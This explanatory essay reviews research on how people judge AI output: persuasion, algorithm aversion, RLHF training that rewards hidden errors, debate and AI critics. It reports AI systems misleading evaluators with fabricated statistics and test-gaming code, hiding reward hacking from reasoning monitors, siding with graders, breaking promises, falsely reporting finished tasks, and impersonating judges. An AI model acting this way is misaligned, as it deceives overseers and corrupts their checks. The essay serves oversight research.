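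Questioning the model may produce more persuasion instead of better evidence. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, a 2026 article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants. When the consultants asked for justification, GPT-4 supplied more statistics to support its first answer. If they persisted, it apologised, praised them and assured them of its effort, but kept the same conclusion. After further objections, it combined claims of credibility, logical arguments and appeals to their partnership.

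*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts the number of consultants at 244, and the 72 may be those who challenged the model. Downes (2026), who writes about learning technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, a model that defended its recommendation may not have been misleading anyone. A log of the model's arguments also can't show how many people they persuaded.

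Other models have the opposite fault of abandoning true answers. Kelley reports in *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* that University of Arizona researchers tested seven models in long conversations and found that they could give way to misinformed users. This is as unhelpful for checking a fact as a model that defends a false answer. In both cases, the user is still doing a reading check, because they are asking the model that made the claim. Searching elsewhere is better, although confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, can distort that too.

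The experiments used old models: GPT-3.5 (2022), GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 (2023), and GPT-4o (2024). Current models are far more capable, so the accuracy figures and the habits of argument may no longer apply. The results about readers are more likely to last. If newer models are right more often and give clearer explanations, readers will have better reason to trust them, but fewer clues in the text to help them spot the remaining errors.

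### Trusting machines too little

Experts sometimes do worse by ignoring a machine's advice than by following it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to use either their usual resources alone or GPT-4 as well. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have distrusted good advice, but others may not have known how to ask for it, since many had little practice with such models.

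Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the rejection of useful advice from a machine. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed that people who had seen an algorithm make some wrong forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. Radiologists may have learned the same distrust from earlier software. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of AI advice, took account of past use of such tools because a senior colleague told the researchers that many radiologists had had bad experiences with them.

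Experience can make this worse. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts in national security gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Confidence helps a senior radiologist overrule a wrong suggestion, but it can also lead experts to reject correct advice.

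Whether deference helps therefore depends on how often the AI is right. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support than without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites an experiment with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect advice lowered accuracy well below what they achieved alone. The same review reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. If so, experts will defer most on the questions they are least able to check.

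Asking people to record their own answer before they see an AI's advice can make them rely on it less. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this and similar measures led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than explanations did, although participants disliked the measures that worked best. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested the approach in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first may therefore protect experts from bad advice partly by making them ignore good advice, which is a serious drawback when the model is usually right.

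## What changes when the author is trained on the reviewer's approval?

In the mammography experiments, the readers' responses did not change the machine's errors. But language model developers collect people's judgments of a model's work and train the model to earn better ones. This training tends to remove the errors reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss, so a high approval rate becomes weaker evidence that the work is right. Researchers have measured this effect in small models, and there are signs of related problems in larger ones.

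### How approval selects errors

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare a sample of a model's outputs. Asking people about every output would cost too much, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their ratings. The first model then produces many more outputs, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the first model to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The reward model also learns the raters' mistakes. If raters tend to believe answers that contain precise statistics, it will give such answers high scores whether or not the statistics are real.

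When raters notice an error, they give a lower score, and training makes similar errors rarer. Errors that raters miss don't lower the score, so these errors can survive training even if neither the developer nor the model intends to deceive.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs (the numbers are made up). Of these, 800 are right, 150 contain visible errors that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 50 contain hidden errors that they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers approve every output in which they catch no error. Training then cuts the number of outputs with visible errors to 15, either by fixing the errors in the other 135 or by turning them into hidden errors.

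| | Before training | If training fixed the errors | If training hid the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 935 | 800 |
| Visible errors | 150 | 15 | 15 |
| Hidden errors | 50 | 50 | 185 |
| Outputs approved | 86% | 98% | 97% |
| Approved outputs that are wrong | 7% | 4.7% | 17% |
| Miss rate | 30% | 72% | 84% |

A developer who looked only at the approval rate would see a large improvement in both cases and could barely tell them apart. A thorough check of 100 approved outputs would distinguish them, since it would find about five errors in one case and 17 in the other. The check would have to find errors the reviewers missed, so repeating their review would not be enough.

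The miss rate more than doubles even if training fixed the visible errors, because most of the remaining errors are ones reviewers were already missing. So a rising miss rate doesn't prove that a model has learned to mislead. The number of missed errors matters more. It falls from 60 to about 47 if training fixed the visible errors, but rises to 168 if training hid them.

In this example, training rewards hiding an error almost as much as fixing it. Fixing a visible error raises the answer's chance of approval from 10% to 100%, and hiding it raises the chance to 90%. Which the model does more often probably depends on which is easier to learn. Getting the answer right may be easiest when the task is well within the model's ability, but when the model cannot do the task, only a convincing wrong answer is likely to be approved. Better reviewers would weaken the incentive to hide errors. If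 they caught half of the hidden errors, hiding one would raise the chance of approval only to 50%.

### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect when nobody encourages the model to mislead. It compared how well people could judge two language models before and after RLHF.

One model answered two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a little under 4,000 words) and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs to solve difficult puzzles. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators did not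 know whether an output came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgments.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgments of answers to this kind of question, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its puzzle. They had noticed that evaluators relied on a few simple tests, and this reward matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another.

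| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance after training, partly because the researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection. The figures for accepted errors cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase cannot come from a change in which questions it got wrong. Evaluators did not try less hard after training. They still used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer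 on the programs.

Many of the more convincing answers contained plausible fabrications. The question-answering model invented evidence before and after training, but its earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. When asked about journals that are free to read, the trained model defended a wrong answer with invented statistics, and an evaluator gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing. The evaluators could have checked any quotation against the passage, but they didn't have time to read the whole passage, which would have taken most people about 15 minutes.

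The trained programming model became good at passing the kind of test people write. One of its faulty programs passed every test an evaluator tried but only 27% of the puzzle's full set. The untrained model's program for the same puzzle passed 58% of the full set, though faulty programs from that model typically failed the evaluator's first test. Training also made faulty programs harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

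Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, rewarding a program only if it passed all the tests. These models became more accurate and misled evaluators much less often when they were wrong. So the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seems to have caused most of the harm.

The experiment is now of little use for estimating how often models mislead people. Both models had about seven billion weights, far fewer than leading models even then, and the evaluators had little time. An expert with a full day would have caught many of the errors. But the experiment is good evidence for the selection effect, because the same people judged the outputs under the same conditions before and after training.

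An existing method of reading a model's internal activity was almost perfect at detecting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the programs in this experiment. Faults that arise by themselves in training may look quite different from planted ones, which matters for anyone who tests oversight by planting faults.

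### A penalty that hid cheating

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, earning a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model might write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. If the model mentions this shortcut in its reasoning, developers can easily catch it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training. But signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention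 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a fair measure of how often the model cheated, there were about 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it did not mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the wording would have seen a great improvement. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention hacking less. It was a small run, and Google did not use the resulting model in any product. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

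A penalty can have this effect without targeting talk of cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used openly available models to reproduce earlier experiments, and applied a common penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. The models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. This may be because the original models rarely wrote about cheating, so the penalty discouraged writing about it more than doing it.

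### Models that side with their grader

The selection effect requires no knowledge of the reviewer. A model might also learn to infer what its grader wants and aim for that, which would let it adapt to a new grader. This is difficult to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developer whenever the grader and developer want the same thing.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to test whether a model sides with its grader or its developer's leaders, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents said that the automatic grader preferred one way of writing code and OpenAI's leaders preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed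 these preferences. If both copies wrote code the way their documents said the grader liked it, the model was siding with the grader. The documents had to describe both preferences because a model that learned only the grader's might reasonably infer that its users wanted the same thing.

The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents described conflicts among users, leaders and European law, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little across versions.

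The researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise less often than the early one when its documents said the grader rewarded honesty. An evaluator who tested it under those conditions would have concluded that training had made it more trustworthy. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second test, in which a model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

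These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests but mixed on the other two. Training on invented documents could also change a model in ways the researchers did not intend. They checked several other explanations, including that later versions absorbed the documents better, and found none that fitted the results adequately. The graders were automatic, so the experiment shows what training against a grader can do, but not that models learn to aim at human reviewers.

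Reinforcement learning may also matter less for some models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-related properties seem to come from its initial training on text and from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen examples. The paper does not extend this finding to other companies' models. If people choose the fine-tuning examples by reading them, however, they can still select ones with hidden errors.

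### Can people check AI research on AI safety?

AI companies hope to use models for alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. People would check the research of one generation of models and use it to decide whether the next is safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this plan could fail even if no model tries to sabotage it. They worry that the models will produce convincing research with errors nobody notices, and that people will then release a dangerous system believing it is safe.

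Bowkis and colleagues distinguish tasks with clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, from tasks without them, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one. On some of these open-ended tasks, human judgment is systematically wrong, so training an AI on human approval will teach it to make errors that people approve of. They give five reasons to expect these errors to be harder to find than those in research by people.

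The first difference is optimisation pressure. Training rewards research that looks right to reviewers, which concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to look. People also write for their reviewers, as junior auditors do when preparing papers for a manager, but the pressure on models is expected to be stronger. The results of Wen and colleagues directly support the claim that this pressure matters.

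Models may make fewer errors overall, which could offset the larger share that reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of the errors in research by people and 84% of those in research by models, as in the example of the 1,000 outputs. The same number would get through if models made a little over a third as many errors as people. That seems achievable on many tasks, where people would be safer relying on the models. But nobody can confirm that models are this accurate on tasks where people can't recognise the errors, and models seem to do worst on the hardest work. When a task has no right answer, a model can earn approval only by appearing to have found one. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing 29% of them.

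Tasks with clear tests are much less exposed to this problem, as the results for models trained on true correctness showed, but the tests have to be complete. Programming has clearer tests than almost any other work, yet evaluators accepted far more faulty programs after the model was trained with only two simple tests per puzzle. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that even clear tasks involve judgment calls. For example, a model that searches another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

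Models may also make mistakes that no person would. In the paper's example, a research agent tests whether a model is scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own, and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the name, it can tell that it is being tested, so its good behaviour is weak evidence that it is not scheming. A reviewer looking for statistical errors could easily overlook this, just as radiologists looking for nodules overlooked a gorilla. But this is the easiest of the five problems to reduce over time. An odd mistake is most dangerous the first time it occurs, because once someone has noticed it, reviewers can add it to a checklist or write software to search for it.

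Correlated errors are a more serious problem. Suppose ten papers each report that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong is at least 5%. Someone who treats the papers as independent evidence will be far too confident in their conclusion, even if none of the papers contains a mistake of its own.

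Human researchers also share assumptions, such as the belief of most nineteenth-century physicists that light travelled through a substance called the aether. But copies of one model also share their training and weights. Using models from different companies would only partly solve this, since AI reviewers tend to make the same errors. Fewer errors per paper would not help much if the remaining errors occurred together. Clear tests would not help much either, because no test shows how far ten findings depend on an unstated assumption.

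The volume of research adds to the difficulty. As with code written by agents, reviewers would have less time for each paper, and more possible connections between papers to consider. Reviewers could ask a model to select the most important papers, but they would then depend on its judgment. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent periodically produce a few new pieces of research that capture what a large body of work has found. A second agent would test each set by trying to predict the original conclusions from it. This would give people less to read, but a set that led to accurate predictions would score well even if the original conclusions were mistaken. More research also helps in one way, because other projects are more likely to run into an error and expose it.

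Finally, making a highly capable system safe may require arguments that even an honest and unhurried expert could not follow or judge. This is the most speculative reason, because it concerns future research and is not based on an existing example. Proof-checking programs could help with the mathematical parts, but someone would still have to decide whether a formal statement that a model is safe captured what matters.

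Later work often exposes errors that reviewers miss. Physicists, for example, eventually gave up the aether because of experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this process works well in physics, but less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. They argue that alignment researchers cannot safely rely on it, because they may discover that an assessment was overconfident only after a dangerous system is released.

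That objection is convincing for a system that could do irreversible harm as soon as it was released, but it applies less to current models. Developers can release a model to a few users first, watch what it does and withdraw it. If they misjudge a coding assistant, the damage is usually on the scale of a lost database. Researchers also learn from each failure which of their methods to distrust. The authors agree that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, partly because the models state their intentions in their reasoning. Google's training run shows how a developer could accidentally lose that advantage.

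Better ratings would weaken the selection effect. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways to train models for work that people judge badly. Developers could train models on similar tasks that are easier to check and hope the skill carries over, but they would need a way to judge the harder task to know whether it had. Or they could help people judge the harder task directly, for example by having models debate each other, though some of the smaller questions in a debate would still require judgment. Existing methods also have no good way to combine findings that may all be wrong for the same reason.

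## Do debate, AI critics and guided research help human judges?

A person judging a capable model's work can get help from other models, which can argue against the answer, look for faults in it, or suggest what to look up. Reading a debate can make people more accurate than they were on their own, but there is little evidence that people with such help do better than they would by simply trusting the model.

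### The test any method must pass

Suppose a model's answers are right with probability a. A judge who accepts them all is also right with probability a. A judge who checks them will correct some wrong answers but also overrule some right ones. If she corrects a share r of the wrong answers and overrules a share f of the right ones, then:

accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)r

She does better than she would by always trusting the model only if r is greater than f × a/(1 − a). If she overrules 5% of right answers, she has to correct more than 15% of the wrong ones when the model is right 75% of the time, and more than 45% when it is right 90% of the time. If the model is right 99% of the time, she lowers accuracy even if she corrects every error.

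Accuracy is a harsh standard when some errors are much worse than others. A reviewer who stops one disastrous action and ten harmless ones may have done her job well. But she must catch a useful share of the errors, and lay people often don't, even with time to research.

### Twenty minutes of research

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 UK freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation of Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then read GPT-4's answer and argument, revised their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a final estimate. The researchers told them the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of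 the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%.

Half of the participants also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research into its answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without guidance, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who accepted every answer would have been right 75% of the time without doing the 16 hours of research.

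Doing the research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had noticed some difference. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias. Many participants took a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the model. One explained that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

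Finding no problem with an answer is some evidence that it is right, and the evidence is stronger if the search was more likely to expose a wrong answer. Suppose a participant is 75% sure of an answer, and her search would never cast doubt on a right one. If she finds nothing, she should become 79% sure if the search had a 20% chance of exposing a wrong answer, and 94% sure if it had an 80% chance. When someone with no medical training reads about surgery for twenty minutes, her search is probably closer to the weaker one.

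GPT-4's guidance was also mediocre. For each of the 12 wrong answers, an expert in the subject judged whether GPT-4's suggested questions would help a non-expert find the error. The experts found at least one helpful question for every answer, but on average they rated only 39% of the questions as helpful, and only 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. People with guidance gained less confidence in right answers than people without it, and gained just as much confidence in wrong answers.

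An earlier experiment by the same team, in which 192 people could question GPT-3.5 freely before answering, gave similar results. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while the people using it were right 69% of the time. A group that also read an argument for each answer scored 73%, which was not reliably different from the model alone.

Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple methods, lay judges and questions with two options, so we can infer little about stronger methods from their results. They also used GPT-4, which is an old model. A current one would probably suggest better things to look up, but it would also be right more often, so a lay person would find it harder to improve on its answers.

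### An earlier success, reconsidered

Samuel Bowman and colleagues had found more encouraging results in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People who could talk to a language model answered hard questions more accurately than the model alone or people without it. Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

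Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found a simpler explanation for part of the result. Some questions came from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. Across 399 attempts at these questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

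That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone without exposing any errors. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 47.5%. The model is right 70% of the time, both on the questions she knows and on the others. If she uses her own knowledge where she has it and the model's answer elsewhere, she scores 79%. But once the model also knows everything she knows, she scores the same as the model and accepts every error it makes.

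The transcripts do not prove that people used this strategy, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers. The strategy also cannot explain the other half of the experiment, in which participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to finish in that time. They could not have known the answers beforehand, and the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy. Some of them may have learned something by questioning the model.

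### Does debate make people more accurate?

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, on the theory that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it.

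In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments in five experiments. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, covering ten little-known scientific and technical developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is more likely to believe that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research.

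| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The judges' improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy was statistically significant, but they started about ten points lower than most other groups. Some of the gain may therefore have occurred because their starting score was low by chance. The percentages imply that this group had only about 92 people, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. The evidence for debate is stronger if we include the people who later took part in discussions. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read a debate and before they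 talked to anyone. Across both groups, people were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate.

Discussion with other people did not improve on that 63.0%, but voting did, reaching 65.3%. In weighted voting, a judge who is 90% confident counts for more than one who is 60% confident, which helps if confident judges are more often right, as they were here. Judges who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after the debate were right 74% of the time. The 65.3% comes from combining judgments that Carro and colleagues had already collected, so a new experiment would be a useful check.

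Debate helped AI judges much less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of one model discussed a debate, the only judge with the correct answer gave it up 26% of the time, while the only judge with a wrong answer switched to the correct one just 18% of the time. In panels of different models, these figures were 19% and 26%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not have come from using different models.

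### Why the results are compatible

Carro and colleagues compared judges with their own earlier opinions, while Recchia and colleagues in effect compared judges with a model free to give its best answer. The consultant in the debate study argued for whichever statement the researchers assigned, so it was wrong half the time, and trusting it would have been no better than guessing.

Before reading any debate, GPT-5.2 picked the true statement 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93%, while the best group of human voters reached 65.3%. People would therefore have been far more accurate if they had let either model choose freely and accepted its answer. The experiment shows that debate can improve on uninformed judgment, but not that it can improve on accepting a model's answer.

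Debate can still be useful, because it is meant for situations where people can't assume that a model is honest. If a deceptive model argues for a falsehood, a judge who is right 60% of the time is better off than one who always believes the model. But overseers will seldom be neutral, because they will usually know the model's answer and that the model is normally right, as the freelancers did. Recchia and colleagues suggest that experiments should recreate this situation by showing judges the model's answer first. They knew of no published test with human judges in which a method had beaten a leading model's freely chosen answer.

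### Rhetoric and lay judges

Debate works only if true arguments are more persuasive than false ones, and style can weaken that advantage. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read an AI debate about a detective story and chose between the real culprit and an innocent suspect. Neither side could invent facts, but in most of the debates one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, professional jargon, a logical fallacy, or anchoring (giving an early piece of information undue weight).

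The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They were meant to work for either side, so they would help a liar as much as an honest debater. Extra length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but none of the four tricks had a statistically significant effect on its own. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick moved at least one AI judge towards the side using it and moved none away. The average is therefore a poor guide to ordinary debates, but a model trained to win would select successful tricks in much the same way.

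None of these experiments used judges with expertise in the subject. The debate studies recruited people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and the experts in the guided-research study checked questions and rated the guidance. Most of the recent work on debate uses AI judges instead of people. Experts might do much better, because a surgeon can tell whether an argument about surgery makes sense and knows where to look for contrary evidence. But they might also gain less from the help, since experienced forecasters and radiologists sometimes discount good advice from a machine.

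### AI critics

An AI critic is a model that looks for faults in a piece of work and describes them to a judge. It needs no opponent, and a person can check each fault it reports. The best-known result comes from a 2022 study by William Saunders and colleagues. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in that study who saw a model's critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people without them. The summaries were much easier to judge than a legal brief or a research paper, and the models were far weaker than today's.

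A critic can also reject a bad answer for the wrong reason. A judge who agrees will seem to have decided correctly, but the real fault will still be there when someone revises the work. Most studies of oversight record only whether the verdict was correct. To allow a stricter test, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled faulty solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, law and programming, and had experts mark or describe the errors. In the published version, they scored models separately on whether they rejected a faulty solution and whether they named the same error as the expert. In one set of programming problems, every argument gives the right verdict on a program but the wrong explanation of its fault.

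*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured both faults caught and false alarms, though with AI judges rather than human ones. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model, in a separate role as critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of the five pairs of strong and weak models tested, the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions that the judge rejected hardly changed. In one of these three pairs, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles on its own.

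In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. Those critics were no better than their judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked solutions much less often once they had the critic's opinion, and summarised that opinion instead of verifying it. Human judges could easily do the same. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, and with only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues cannot separate these two causes from each other or from general ability.

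A single critique produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Human reviewers could therefore read one critique and spend the remaining time checking it.

AI models can also prefer their own output to better human work. The research group Epoch AI found this in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), when it tested models on tasks drawn from its own work. A critic with this preference may overlook faults in work like its own and raise false alarms about work by people. A critic from another developer might help, though not with errors the two models share.

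### Training with a critic

A critic could also make it safer to train a model on a judge's approval, by showing the judge errors that the judge would otherwise reward. Elasky and colleagues tested only whether a critic improves the judge's verdicts and did not train a model on them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train a model on a judge's verdicts, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human raters.

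The Google DeepMind team trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the ordinary version, a solver wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the answer was correct, and the solver's reward was the share of yes votes. The debate version added a critic, which was the same model with different instructions. If the solver received a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. The judge never saw the true answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy.

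Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge. It impersonated the judge or a critic in inserted comments, declared problems flawed and wrote in an authoritative tone. After 30% of training, about 90% of its solutions contained some impersonation. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the impersonation did not develop and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and at 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the solver for true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because on a task with no known answers, a developer can't see accuracy start to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

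The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left too little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic trained this way will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. They also report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues on easier problems, solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

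Even with the limit, the critic quibbled about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Instructions to be honest made no difference, because its reward depended only on the solver losing. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them even though it could have checked them against the solution it had been given.

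Letting the solver reply helped this weakened judge a lot, although the solver's replies also became aggressive. A reply gave no advantage with the normal judge, which fits the finding that one critique provides most of the benefit. A rebuttal may be worth adding mainly when the judge can't check the critic's claims itself.

Another approach removes the incentive to win. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which two models that disagree look for the exact point in dispute and may change their minds. Weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate. But the method assumes that both models are honest, and when they agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer, so the judge's ability hardly matters. The method is a good way to improve answers from trustworthy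 models, but it offers little protection if both make the same mistake or one is deliberately misleading.

### When the human makes the mistake

In theoretical work on debate, researchers study how a person could judge an argument too long to read. The debaters break a claim into smaller ones, then break one of those down further, until a person can settle what remains. But a dishonest debater can build an argument containing an error that even an equally capable opponent cannot find efficiently. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

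*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes penalising arguments that depend too heavily on each piece of evidence. Suppose an AI debater claims that most of 99 papers support a method, and lists 66 that do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support the method, so at least 17 of the 66 are misrepresented. An opponent who checks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding a misrepresented paper, and ten independent picks would find one about 95% of the time. If the debater lists only 50 papers, a single misrepresented one would overturn the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the proposed rules, the opponent could win without checking any papers, by showing that the argument depends on every one of the 50.

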